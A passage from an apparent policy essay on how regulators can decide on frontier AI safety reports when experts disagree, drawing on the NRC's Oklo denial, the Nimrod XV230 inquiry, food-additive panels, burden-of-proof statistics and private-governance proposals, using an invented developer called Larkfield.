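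The result of a consensus test for frontier AI would depend almost entirely on who applied it. Larkfield could hire a consultancy to find three biologists willing to sign a statement about the 24-person trial. If a regulator applied the test honestly, Larkfield and most of its competitors would fail, because researchers haven't agreed how much help to novices is too much.

Food toxicologists have standard tests, and the chemicals they test don't change afterward. There are also far more of them than there are frontier model evaluators. If food companies kept choosing the same ten people from so many, AI companies would probably rely on a small group too. The FDA's 2022 guidance on avoiding conflicts of interest on company panels isn't binding. In March 2025, the US health secretary told the agency to explore ending the practice of companies deciding for themselves whether their ingredients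 are safe.

The requirement that key data be public is worth keeping because it would stop a developer from claiming broad scientific support for a test that only its own staff and a paid panel had seen.

### Reactors: a refusal for missing answers

Oklo, a California company, applied to the NRC in March 2020 for a licence to build and run Aurora, a small reactor of unusual design, in Idaho. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*, the reactor would have used heat pipes to carry heat from its core and produced about 1.5 megawatts of electricity. Oklo's application was the first to build and run an advanced reactor that the NRC had accepted for review.

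The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found large gaps in Oklo's application from the start. It would usually have listed them and waited for Oklo to fill them before accepting the application. Instead, it accepted the application and planned to spend about five months on four basic topics before scheduling the full review. The NRC's denial letter, *Oklo Inc* (2022), describes what happened next.

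| What Oklo sent | How the NRC replied |
|---|---|
| Answers in October 2020 to formal questions from September | In November it closed one topic, on which regulations applied, and asked for more about accidents and safety equipment |
| Two reports on its methods in July 2021 | In August it named five areas where the first report needed more information and three where the second did |
| Revised versions of both reports in October 2021 | In January 2022 it found no new substantive information and denied the application |

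There were three rounds, counting Oklo's written answers. The NRC also held public meetings and examined some of the company's internal documents. At Oklo's request, the technical review was on hold for about half of the time.

Two gaps remained at the end. First, the NRC couldn't tell how Oklo had arrived at its "maximum credible accident", the worst accident the company considered realistic. The second gap was the classification of the reactor's parts, which determines which parts must meet the strictest safety requirements. Oklo claimed that no part had to meet those requirements in order to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. That might have been true of such a small reactor, but Oklo hadn't explained why in enough detail. The NRC had included the questions about quality assurance, which also remained open, in this second gap.

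The industry already had an established method for choosing which accidents to analyse, and Oklo had taken part in a pilot of it before choosing its own approach. The NRC was willing to consider the new approach, but it wanted a procedure that someone else could repeat, and Oklo's reports mostly described concepts.

The NRC could deny the application without finding Aurora unsafe, because a reactor can't operate until the NRC has found it safe enough. The commission's rules let its staff deny an application if the applicant doesn't answer a request for information within 30 days or by another deadline the staff set. Oklo could apply again, and the NRC wrote in its letter that the denial was "not a determination on the safety, security, or merits of the application".

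Oklo could also challenge the decision by demanding a hearing within 30 days, according to the Federal Register's *Oklo Power LLC, a subsidiary of Oklo Inc.; Oklo Aurora Combined License* (2022). At the hearing, it would have had to point to the specific statements in its documents that answered the questions. This made the dispute much narrower than one about whether the reactor was safe. Engineers still had to judge whether an answer was good enough, but they could do so by comparing the question with the reply.

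Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, told Morning Consult that he was disappointed with the NRC's communication, since its staff had seemed enthusiastic at a meeting in November 2021. He still expected to start the reactor by 2025, but the company didn't break ground until September of that year. It has since turned to the Department of Energy, which in June 2026 approved a preliminary safety analysis for an Aurora reactor in Idaho under a programme meant to speed up new designs, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026). Oklo is still seeking NRC licences for later commercial plants. The department's approval doesn't show that the NRC was wrong in 2022, because it reviewed later documents. But a developer that fails to satisfy one regulator may seek approval from another, which a government that wants faster progress may provide.

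An AI regulator could adopt the NRC's approach without waiting for better science. It could ask Larkfield which version of the model the participants used, and how a trial with twelve people in each group could have detected a doubling of their success rate. If Larkfield didn't answer after several requests, the regulator could end the review. The regulator would need staff who could recognise an evasive answer, but they wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous the model was.

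Refusing an application because questions go unanswered works only if the product has to wait for approval. Oklo could not build its reactor without answering the NRC, but a developer that had already released its model could ignore questions and keep selling it. The NRC also knows what any reactor must do to be safe, so it knew which questions to ask about a design it had never seen. AI evaluators have no comparable list of functions that every safe model must perform. The NRC took almost 22 months to refuse Oklo's application, which would be far too slow for AI.

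### Aircraft: the adviser who hadn't read the reports

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed about eighteen months earlier, that was supposed to identify this kind of danger.

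The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how each failed.

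- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and it deliberately didn't disclose how much was outstanding.
- The ministry's team gave the project to a fairly junior person and didn't read BAE's reports carefully. It then rated the fire hazard as "Tolerable".
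- QinetiQ never clarified what its role was. It sent someone who was poorly briefed to the most important meeting and approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

The underlying reason was that nearly everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case seemed like paperwork. But there had been warnings in the long history of fuel leaks and in the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004. The ministry had decades of data on the aircraft, but according to UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, which reproduces part of the review, managers weren't monitoring trends in the leaks or analysing past duct failures.

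Haddon-Cave had the advantage of knowing which hazard had probably killed the crew. BAE Systems apologised for failings in its work but said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But many of the faults could be found without hindsight or knowing the exact cause of the fire. Anyone who read the reports in 2004 could have seen that a large share of the hazards were still open.

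This is also why a lawyer could lead the inquiry. He had help from NASA, the US military and Britain's civil aviation and workplace safety regulators, among others, but much of the case depended on who had read what and what they had said at meetings, and he didn't need to settle a scientific controversy. In a statement that December, he noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent authority for military aircraft.

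In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) warned of a "false comfort" in consensus and said he preferred an awkward person at the back of the room asking difficult questions. He also said that safety cases had become too long, too obscure and too often the work of outside contractors. He had recommended shorter ones called "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered and rejected the idea.

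The Nimrod case suggests that an independent reviewer's signature may not be enough for an AI law to rely on. QinetiQ was independent of the manufacturer and had the expertise, yet it signed off a flawed safety case. A law could also require reviewers to list the documents they read and the questions they left open. In Larkfield's case, that would show whether the auditor had read the test logs or only a summary of them.

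Thirty years of flying gave false reassurance about an aircraft, so a few months of use can't tell a reviewer much about a rare catastrophe. The same limit applies to the months of public use that partly reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6.

An inquiry after a disaster would be a poor substitute for review before release. Haddon-Cave could explain the loss of one aircraft, and the ministry could then fix the others. If a model had helped someone cause an epidemic, the inquiry would come too late for many people. Haddon-Cave's investigators could also trace the dangerous pipe to a design decision made in about 1969, while AI researchers usually can't trace a model's behaviour to a particular part of the model.

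### Refusing is easier than approving

The four cases differ in how much the people judging the file had to work with.

| | Failure data | Design | Test methods | Independent specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Decades of trials and reports of side effects | Fixed molecule | Controlled trials | Many |
| Food additives | Extensive for old ingredients, less for new ones | Fixed substance | Standard toxicology tests | Many, though companies kept using a few |
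| Oklo's reactor | Extensive for older reactors, little for this one | New, and meant to be complete before approval | Established ones existed, but Oklo chose its own | The NRC's own staff |
| Nimrod | Over 30 years of flying, badly analysed | Old, with several modifications | Established, but badly applied | Available, but didn't read the reports |
| Frontier AI | A few years, with almost nothing on catastrophes | New models every few months | Few that researchers have settled | Few, many with ties to developers |

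The Nimrod's assessors had nearly everything that AI reviewers lack, and they still approved a dangerous aircraft. The NRC had no operating record for Aurora and had never seen the methods Oklo used, but it could refuse the application because Oklo had to justify those methods. A regulator can therefore reject a weak file even when data are missing and tests are immature.

The FDA can approve a drug because a large, well-run trial gives it a positive reason to. No frontier developer can yet offer a regulator equally convincing evidence about catastrophic risk, so even a good safety file is hard to approve with any confidence. An AI regulator that copied the NRC's power to refuse applications would soon have to decide what to do about developers that had answered every question as well as current science allows.

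## How can a regulator decide when experts do not agree?

When experts disagree about a safety report, the regulator needs a rule for models that nobody has shown to be either safe or dangerous. The choice of rule can decide whether a developer with a weak report, like the invented Larkfield, may release its model. One rule would keep Larkfield's model off the market, while another would allow its release once Larkfield had rewritten a sentence.

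Scientists can't decide on scientific grounds alone how strict the rule should be. A stricter rule stops more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones, so the choice depends on which mistake people would rather risk.

### Questions that science can't settle

In *Science and trans-science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) called questions "trans-scientific" if people can ask them of science but science can't answer them. One of his examples was the effect of low doses of radiation. If the harm is proportional to the dose, the yearly exposure that standard-setters then accepted would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Detecting this increase with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

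Another example was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers had calculated at around one in ten million per reactor per year. To check that figure directly, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. The calculation also left out any kind of failure nobody had thought of.

Larkfield's trial raises the mouse problem on a smaller scale. Larkfield would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of novices' success rate, but about 2,100 to detect a rise of a fifth, from one in six to one in five. If the regulator keeps asking about smaller effects, it will eventually require a trial too large for anyone to run.

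Weinberg also applied his term "trans-science" to questions of value, such as which research deserves funding. A letter to the journal that published him, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with those it can't answer yet. A regulator needs that distinction because researchers could probably find out whether people who write good plans also succeed in a laboratory, but not how much risk the public should accept.

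### Where acceptable risk enters the report

Regulators have a reason to blur the distinction between science and policy. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, Wagner (1995) argued that US agencies routinely exaggerated the part science played in their decisions so that they could avoid answering for their policy choices. Some officials did this deliberately, while others thought they were reporting science. Courts encouraged it because they deferred to agencies' scientific findings but tended to second-guess their policies.

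Wendy Wagner, a law professor, used the example of an agency that wants to know how much formaldehyde in drinking water would cause cancer in one person in a million. The agency starts with results from animals that received high doses.

1. The agency decides whether to count all tumours or only malignant ones. This is a policy choice.
2. It calculates how often the animals developed tumours, which is science.
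3. It picks a curve to estimate the effect of low doses. Several curves are scientifically plausible, so this is largely policy.
4. It decides how much more sensitive people are than animals. Many agencies assume a factor of 100 to be cautious.

The agency then publishes a single number that looks like a measurement. For the sweetener saccharin, the choice of curve alone could change the estimate from one death per billion exposed people to 1,200 cancer cases per million.

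Larkfield's claim of "no significant help" hides similar choices. Larkfield used a conventional significance test, which is much better at avoiding false alarms about a harmless model than at avoiding missing a dangerous one. A trial of this size would miss a true doubling about 84% of the time. Larkfield also compared its model only with the internet, although a comparison with rival AI models might matter more to a regulator. And it never said how much help would count as significant, so readers can't tell how much risk it was willing to accept.

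Wagner proposed requiring agencies to list every question that science could not answer, what they chose in each case, and why. Courts would check the list and then defer to the choices. As a milder reform, she suggested that agencies compare the economic consequences of two scientifically plausible standards, one based on cautious assumptions and one on tolerant ones.

A regulator could adapt this by publishing two verdicts on Larkfield. The report would pass on the tolerant assumptions that written plans are weak evidence about laboratory work and that any increase short of a doubling is acceptable. It would fail on cautious assumptions, with the regulator using the top of the confidence interval, a 51-percentage-point increase in success. Readers would see that the verdicts differed mostly because of the assumptions.

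In *The Reverse Science Charade*, even an industry lawyer, Conrad (2003), called Wagner's article one of the decade's most significant on environmental regulation. But some scholars doubt that anyone can separate science from policy so neatly. Choosing a curve, for instance, requires some biology. A list of choices would still be useful even if some items were partly scientific, provided the regulator didn't use "policy" as an excuse to ignore evidence.

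### Five rules for a disputed report

| Rule | Verdict on Larkfield's report | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must prove safety | Fails, because the trial can't rule out a doubling | Blocking a safe model |
| The regulator must prove a fault | Fails for overconfidence, then passes once Larkfield rewrites the claim | Passing a dangerous model |
| The report fails only if it omits an agreed minimum | Passes if the minimum is a list of tests; fails if it includes stating what the trial could have missed | Passing a model whose danger isn't covered by the minimum |
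| The report passes if the developer followed a sound procedure | Fails if the procedure required a trial large enough to detect a doubling | Passing a dangerous model after careful but uninformative work |
| Disputed points lead to limited release with monitoring | Larkfield may release the model to some users | Missing rare misuse, while delaying benefits for everyone else |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose 100 developers each run a novice trial. Ten of their models double novices' success from one in six to one in three, and the other 90 don't help at all. The regulator has only the trial results and can use either of two rules. It can block every model unless the developer rules out a doubling, or it can pass every model unless the results show that it helps. With the usual 95% intervals, it would make roughly these mistakes:

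| Rule and mistake | 12 people per group | 100 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must rule out a doubling: harmless models blocked | 73 of 90 | 10 of 90 |
| Developer must rule out a doubling: dangerous models passed | Fewer than 1 of 10 | Fewer than 1 of 10 |
| Regulator must show that the model helps: harmless models blocked | 2 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Regulator must show that the model helps: dangerous models passed | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

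With small trials, the regulator blocks most harmless models if developers must prove safety, and passes most dangerous ones if officials must prove danger. With larger trials, it judges most models correctly under either rule. The state AI acts mostly put the burden of proof on officials, so officials have the most to gain from better trials and developers have little reason to pay for them.

A regulator can avoid much of this argument by enforcing only a minimum that experts already accept. If that minimum required only red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities, Larkfield would meet it. Requiring every report to state the smallest effect its trial could reliably detect would be more useful, and few statisticians would oppose it.

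American environmental law offers some evidence that regulators can set a minimum faster than they can find the safe level. By 1987, agencies had issued less than 15% of the standards they needed under laws that based limits on health science. Congress then required the best available pollution controls for air and water instead. According to Wagner, approaches of this kind produced on average three times as many final standards in the same time. But the best available control may be stricter than necessary or much too weak, and an AI law that required the best available safeguards would have the same problem.

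A procedural rule can work when experts disagree about the answer but agree on how to look for it. Two biologists with opposite views of Larkfield's model might both approve a plan that fixed the task, the number of participants and the pass mark in advance. They could have rejected a plan with 24 participants before Larkfield spent any money on it. But people may follow the steps without thinking, as the Nimrod's safety assessors did.

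Under limited release, Larkfield might offer the full model to university laboratories whose staff it has vetted, and give the public a version that refuses detailed laboratory questions. Developers have already restricted some models to vetted users. But monitoring could miss rare misuse, and limited release can't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Changing the product can also make the disputed question less important. When Weinberg wrote, scientists couldn't settle how harmful the permitted radiation from reactors was. Engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the permitted amount or less, and regulators began lowering the limit. If Larkfield removed the most dangerous biology from its training data and tested the resulting model, the experts might have much less to argue about.

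### Should the developer have to prove safety?

Yoshua Bengio has argued for a strict version of the first rule. In November 2023 he told The Logic, a Canadian news site, that companies should have to show independent scientists commissioned by the government that their systems are safe before they get a licence. He said the government should then monitor them and withdraw the licence for bad conduct (Hemmadi, 2023, *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute, will deliver landmark report*).

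This puts the work on the developer, which has the model, the test logs and the money. As with new drugs, officials could refuse a licence without first finding a danger. But when Bengio described the proposal in the interview, he didn't say what would happen if the scientists disagreed. If three out of five accepted Larkfield's evidence, the licence would depend on whether the law required a majority or unanimity. A government could also get the result it wanted by choosing the five scientists.

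Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, think developers are far from having such proof. They wrote the essay for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that presents its contributors' own views. They examined five companies' frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found that the companies guarded against dangers they had listed but didn't allow for any they had missed. None of the frameworks stated what level of remaining risk would be acceptable or gave a process for estimating probabilities.

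Collman and colleagues give Anthropic's policy at the time as one example. Anthropic wrote that it didn't yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments, but it also promised a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that not knowing about a danger isn't evidence that the danger is small. They would ask Larkfield how likely it is that all three of its tests missed a dangerous ability, and Larkfield has no estimate.

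They want developers to publish numbers, even guesses, so that others can criticise them. That would be better than "no significant help", because a biologist can argue with an estimate of 2%. But Weinberg's objection to the reactor calculations applies too, since nobody can measure the chance of a failure that nobody has imagined. Two honest teams' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. A regulator that used such an estimate as a pass mark would be repeating the charade that Wagner described.

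Most frontier models would probably fail to meet this burden of proof and be delayed. Collman and colleagues would accept the delays because they think building superintelligence with current understanding would most likely end in disaster. Someone who expects great benefits from AI, or fears that a rival country will build it first, would see the delays as a serious loss. Better novice trials wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

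### The danger of early standards

Others worry that regulators will adopt poor tests too soon. When California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that national and international standards were still developing. It feared that a separate Californian regime would add to the patchwork of rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

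The worry is reasonable, even though the alliance's members would bear the costs of such a regime. If a regulator had made the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro compulsory in the spring of 2026, it would have been enforcing a discredited test by July. Companies also train staff and buy software to meet a required test, which gives them a reason to defend it after it stops being useful.

Singer and colleagues respond to this dilemma by treating SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. This works only if the state receives information that could change legislators' minds. Legislators would learn very little from a published summary reporting "no significant help", but the results for all 24 participants would at least show them how small the trial was.

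The warning applies most strongly to rules that name a particular test. It applies much less to duties to keep raw results, answer officials' questions and report what a trial could have missed, because those duties remain useful when the tests change.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, wants competing private regulators to write the technical rules. In *Private Governance*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, she explained that elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable, and the private regulators would work out what developers must do to stay within that limit. She thinks governments move too slowly to write detailed rules for AI and lack information that people in the market have.

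Her division fits Weinberg's distinction well because it leaves the question of value with the public, but it would be harder to maintain in practice. The podcast's host gave "AI systems must not enable the development of bioweapons" as an example of a government goal. That goal doesn't specify whether doubling a novice's chance of writing a good plan is too much. Unless the government set a numerical limit, the private regulator would have to choose one.

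*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a version in more detail. A government commission would license several private bodies to set security and safety standards. A developer could volunteer for certification by one of them, which would audit the developer every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Dean Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies that such a law would protect.

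Ball expects the private bodies to try different methods, which might make expert disagreement useful. One could require novice trials with 200 people while another relied on stronger safeguards. But catastrophes are so rare that both bodies might go years without one, and nobody would learn which method was better.

One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Larkfield would look for one that accepts trials with 24 people, and stricter private regulators that lost clients as a result would be tempted to lower their own standards. Food companies that choose their own safety panels have a similar incentive to pick lenient ones.

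Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would end the legal protection of all its clients. If Larkfield and a rival both used a lax regulator and the rival's model caused a disaster, Larkfield would lose its protection too. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid lax regulators.

This should deter a small developer from joining a regulator with a bad reputation. It might not work if all the largest developers chose the same lenient regulator, because revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits. The commission might hesitate to do that, and developers might then feel safer in a large group. The penalty would also probably come after someone had been hurt. The commission could reduce the problem by rechecking a sample of each regulator's audits and publishing the results.

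California's final version of SB 813 has the state recognise private assessors, but it doesn't include the strong legal protection that would attract developers. On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom issued an order that brought some of SB 813's deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The order also raises the possibility of placing these assessors inside frontier AI companies. If they worked there every day, they would learn more than an annual auditor but might also become friendlier with the people they assess.

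### Making use of disagreement

Some disagreements don't affect the decision. Suppose wrongly blocking Larkfield's model would cost $500 million, and releasing it would cost $50 billion on average if it were dangerous (both figures are invented). On those costs alone, the regulator should block the model if the chance that it is dangerous is above about 1%. If one expert puts the chance at 3% and another at 30%, both estimates favour blocking. If the estimates are 0.2% and 5%, the regulator needs to know why they differ.

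The regulator should then publish the dissent with names, reasons and any financial ties. Readers learn much more from "Four experts accepted the trial and two rejected it because it tested only written plans" than from "the panel had concerns". Publishing these details also makes it harder for the regulator to present a policy choice as a scientific finding. Some experts may speak less freely if a developer they hope to work with will see their names, so the regulator could withhold an expert's name, but still publish the reasons, when the expert has good grounds for asking.

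Next, the regulator can ask each expert what evidence would change their view. One biologist might say she would accept Larkfield's conclusion if people who wrote good plans did no better in a laboratory than people who wrote bad ones. Another might say that any extra help to novices is unacceptable, however small. The first answer describes an experiment, but the second is a judgement about acceptable risk, which ministers or legislators should make.

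Experts disagree about whether to hold such arguments in public hearings. Weinberg favoured formal hearings with opposing sides for trans-scientific questions, partly because cross-examination can force scientists to admit where their knowledge ends. He complained that neither side in a dispute about low-level radiation had been willing to say that science couldn't resolve the question. Wagner (2005), in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, warned that contests between interested parties make it harder to tell science from policy, and that the presiding officials sometimes lack the competence to judge. A regulator could have disinterested scientists assess the quality of Larkfield's trial, and limit the public hearing to how much risk to accept.

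The first biologist's experiment wouldn't require Larkfield's model. Researchers could ask a few hundred novices to write plans for a harmless laboratory task, then let all of them try it. If the plans didn't predict success, every developer that relied on written plans would have to find a better test. Because all of these developers would benefit from the result, the regulator could reasonably split the cost between them while choosing the researchers itself. The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the laboratory, so the regulator could allow a limited release while it waited for the results.

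The regulator also needs to set a review date and decide in advance what happens if the evidence isn't available by then. If Larkfield's restrictions end automatically, the company has a reason to delay the experiment. If its permission ends instead, it has a reason to help finish on time, but it could lose that permission because of a delay the researchers caused. The regulator could allow one short extension in that case. It should hold the review earlier if there is a new model or a serious incident.
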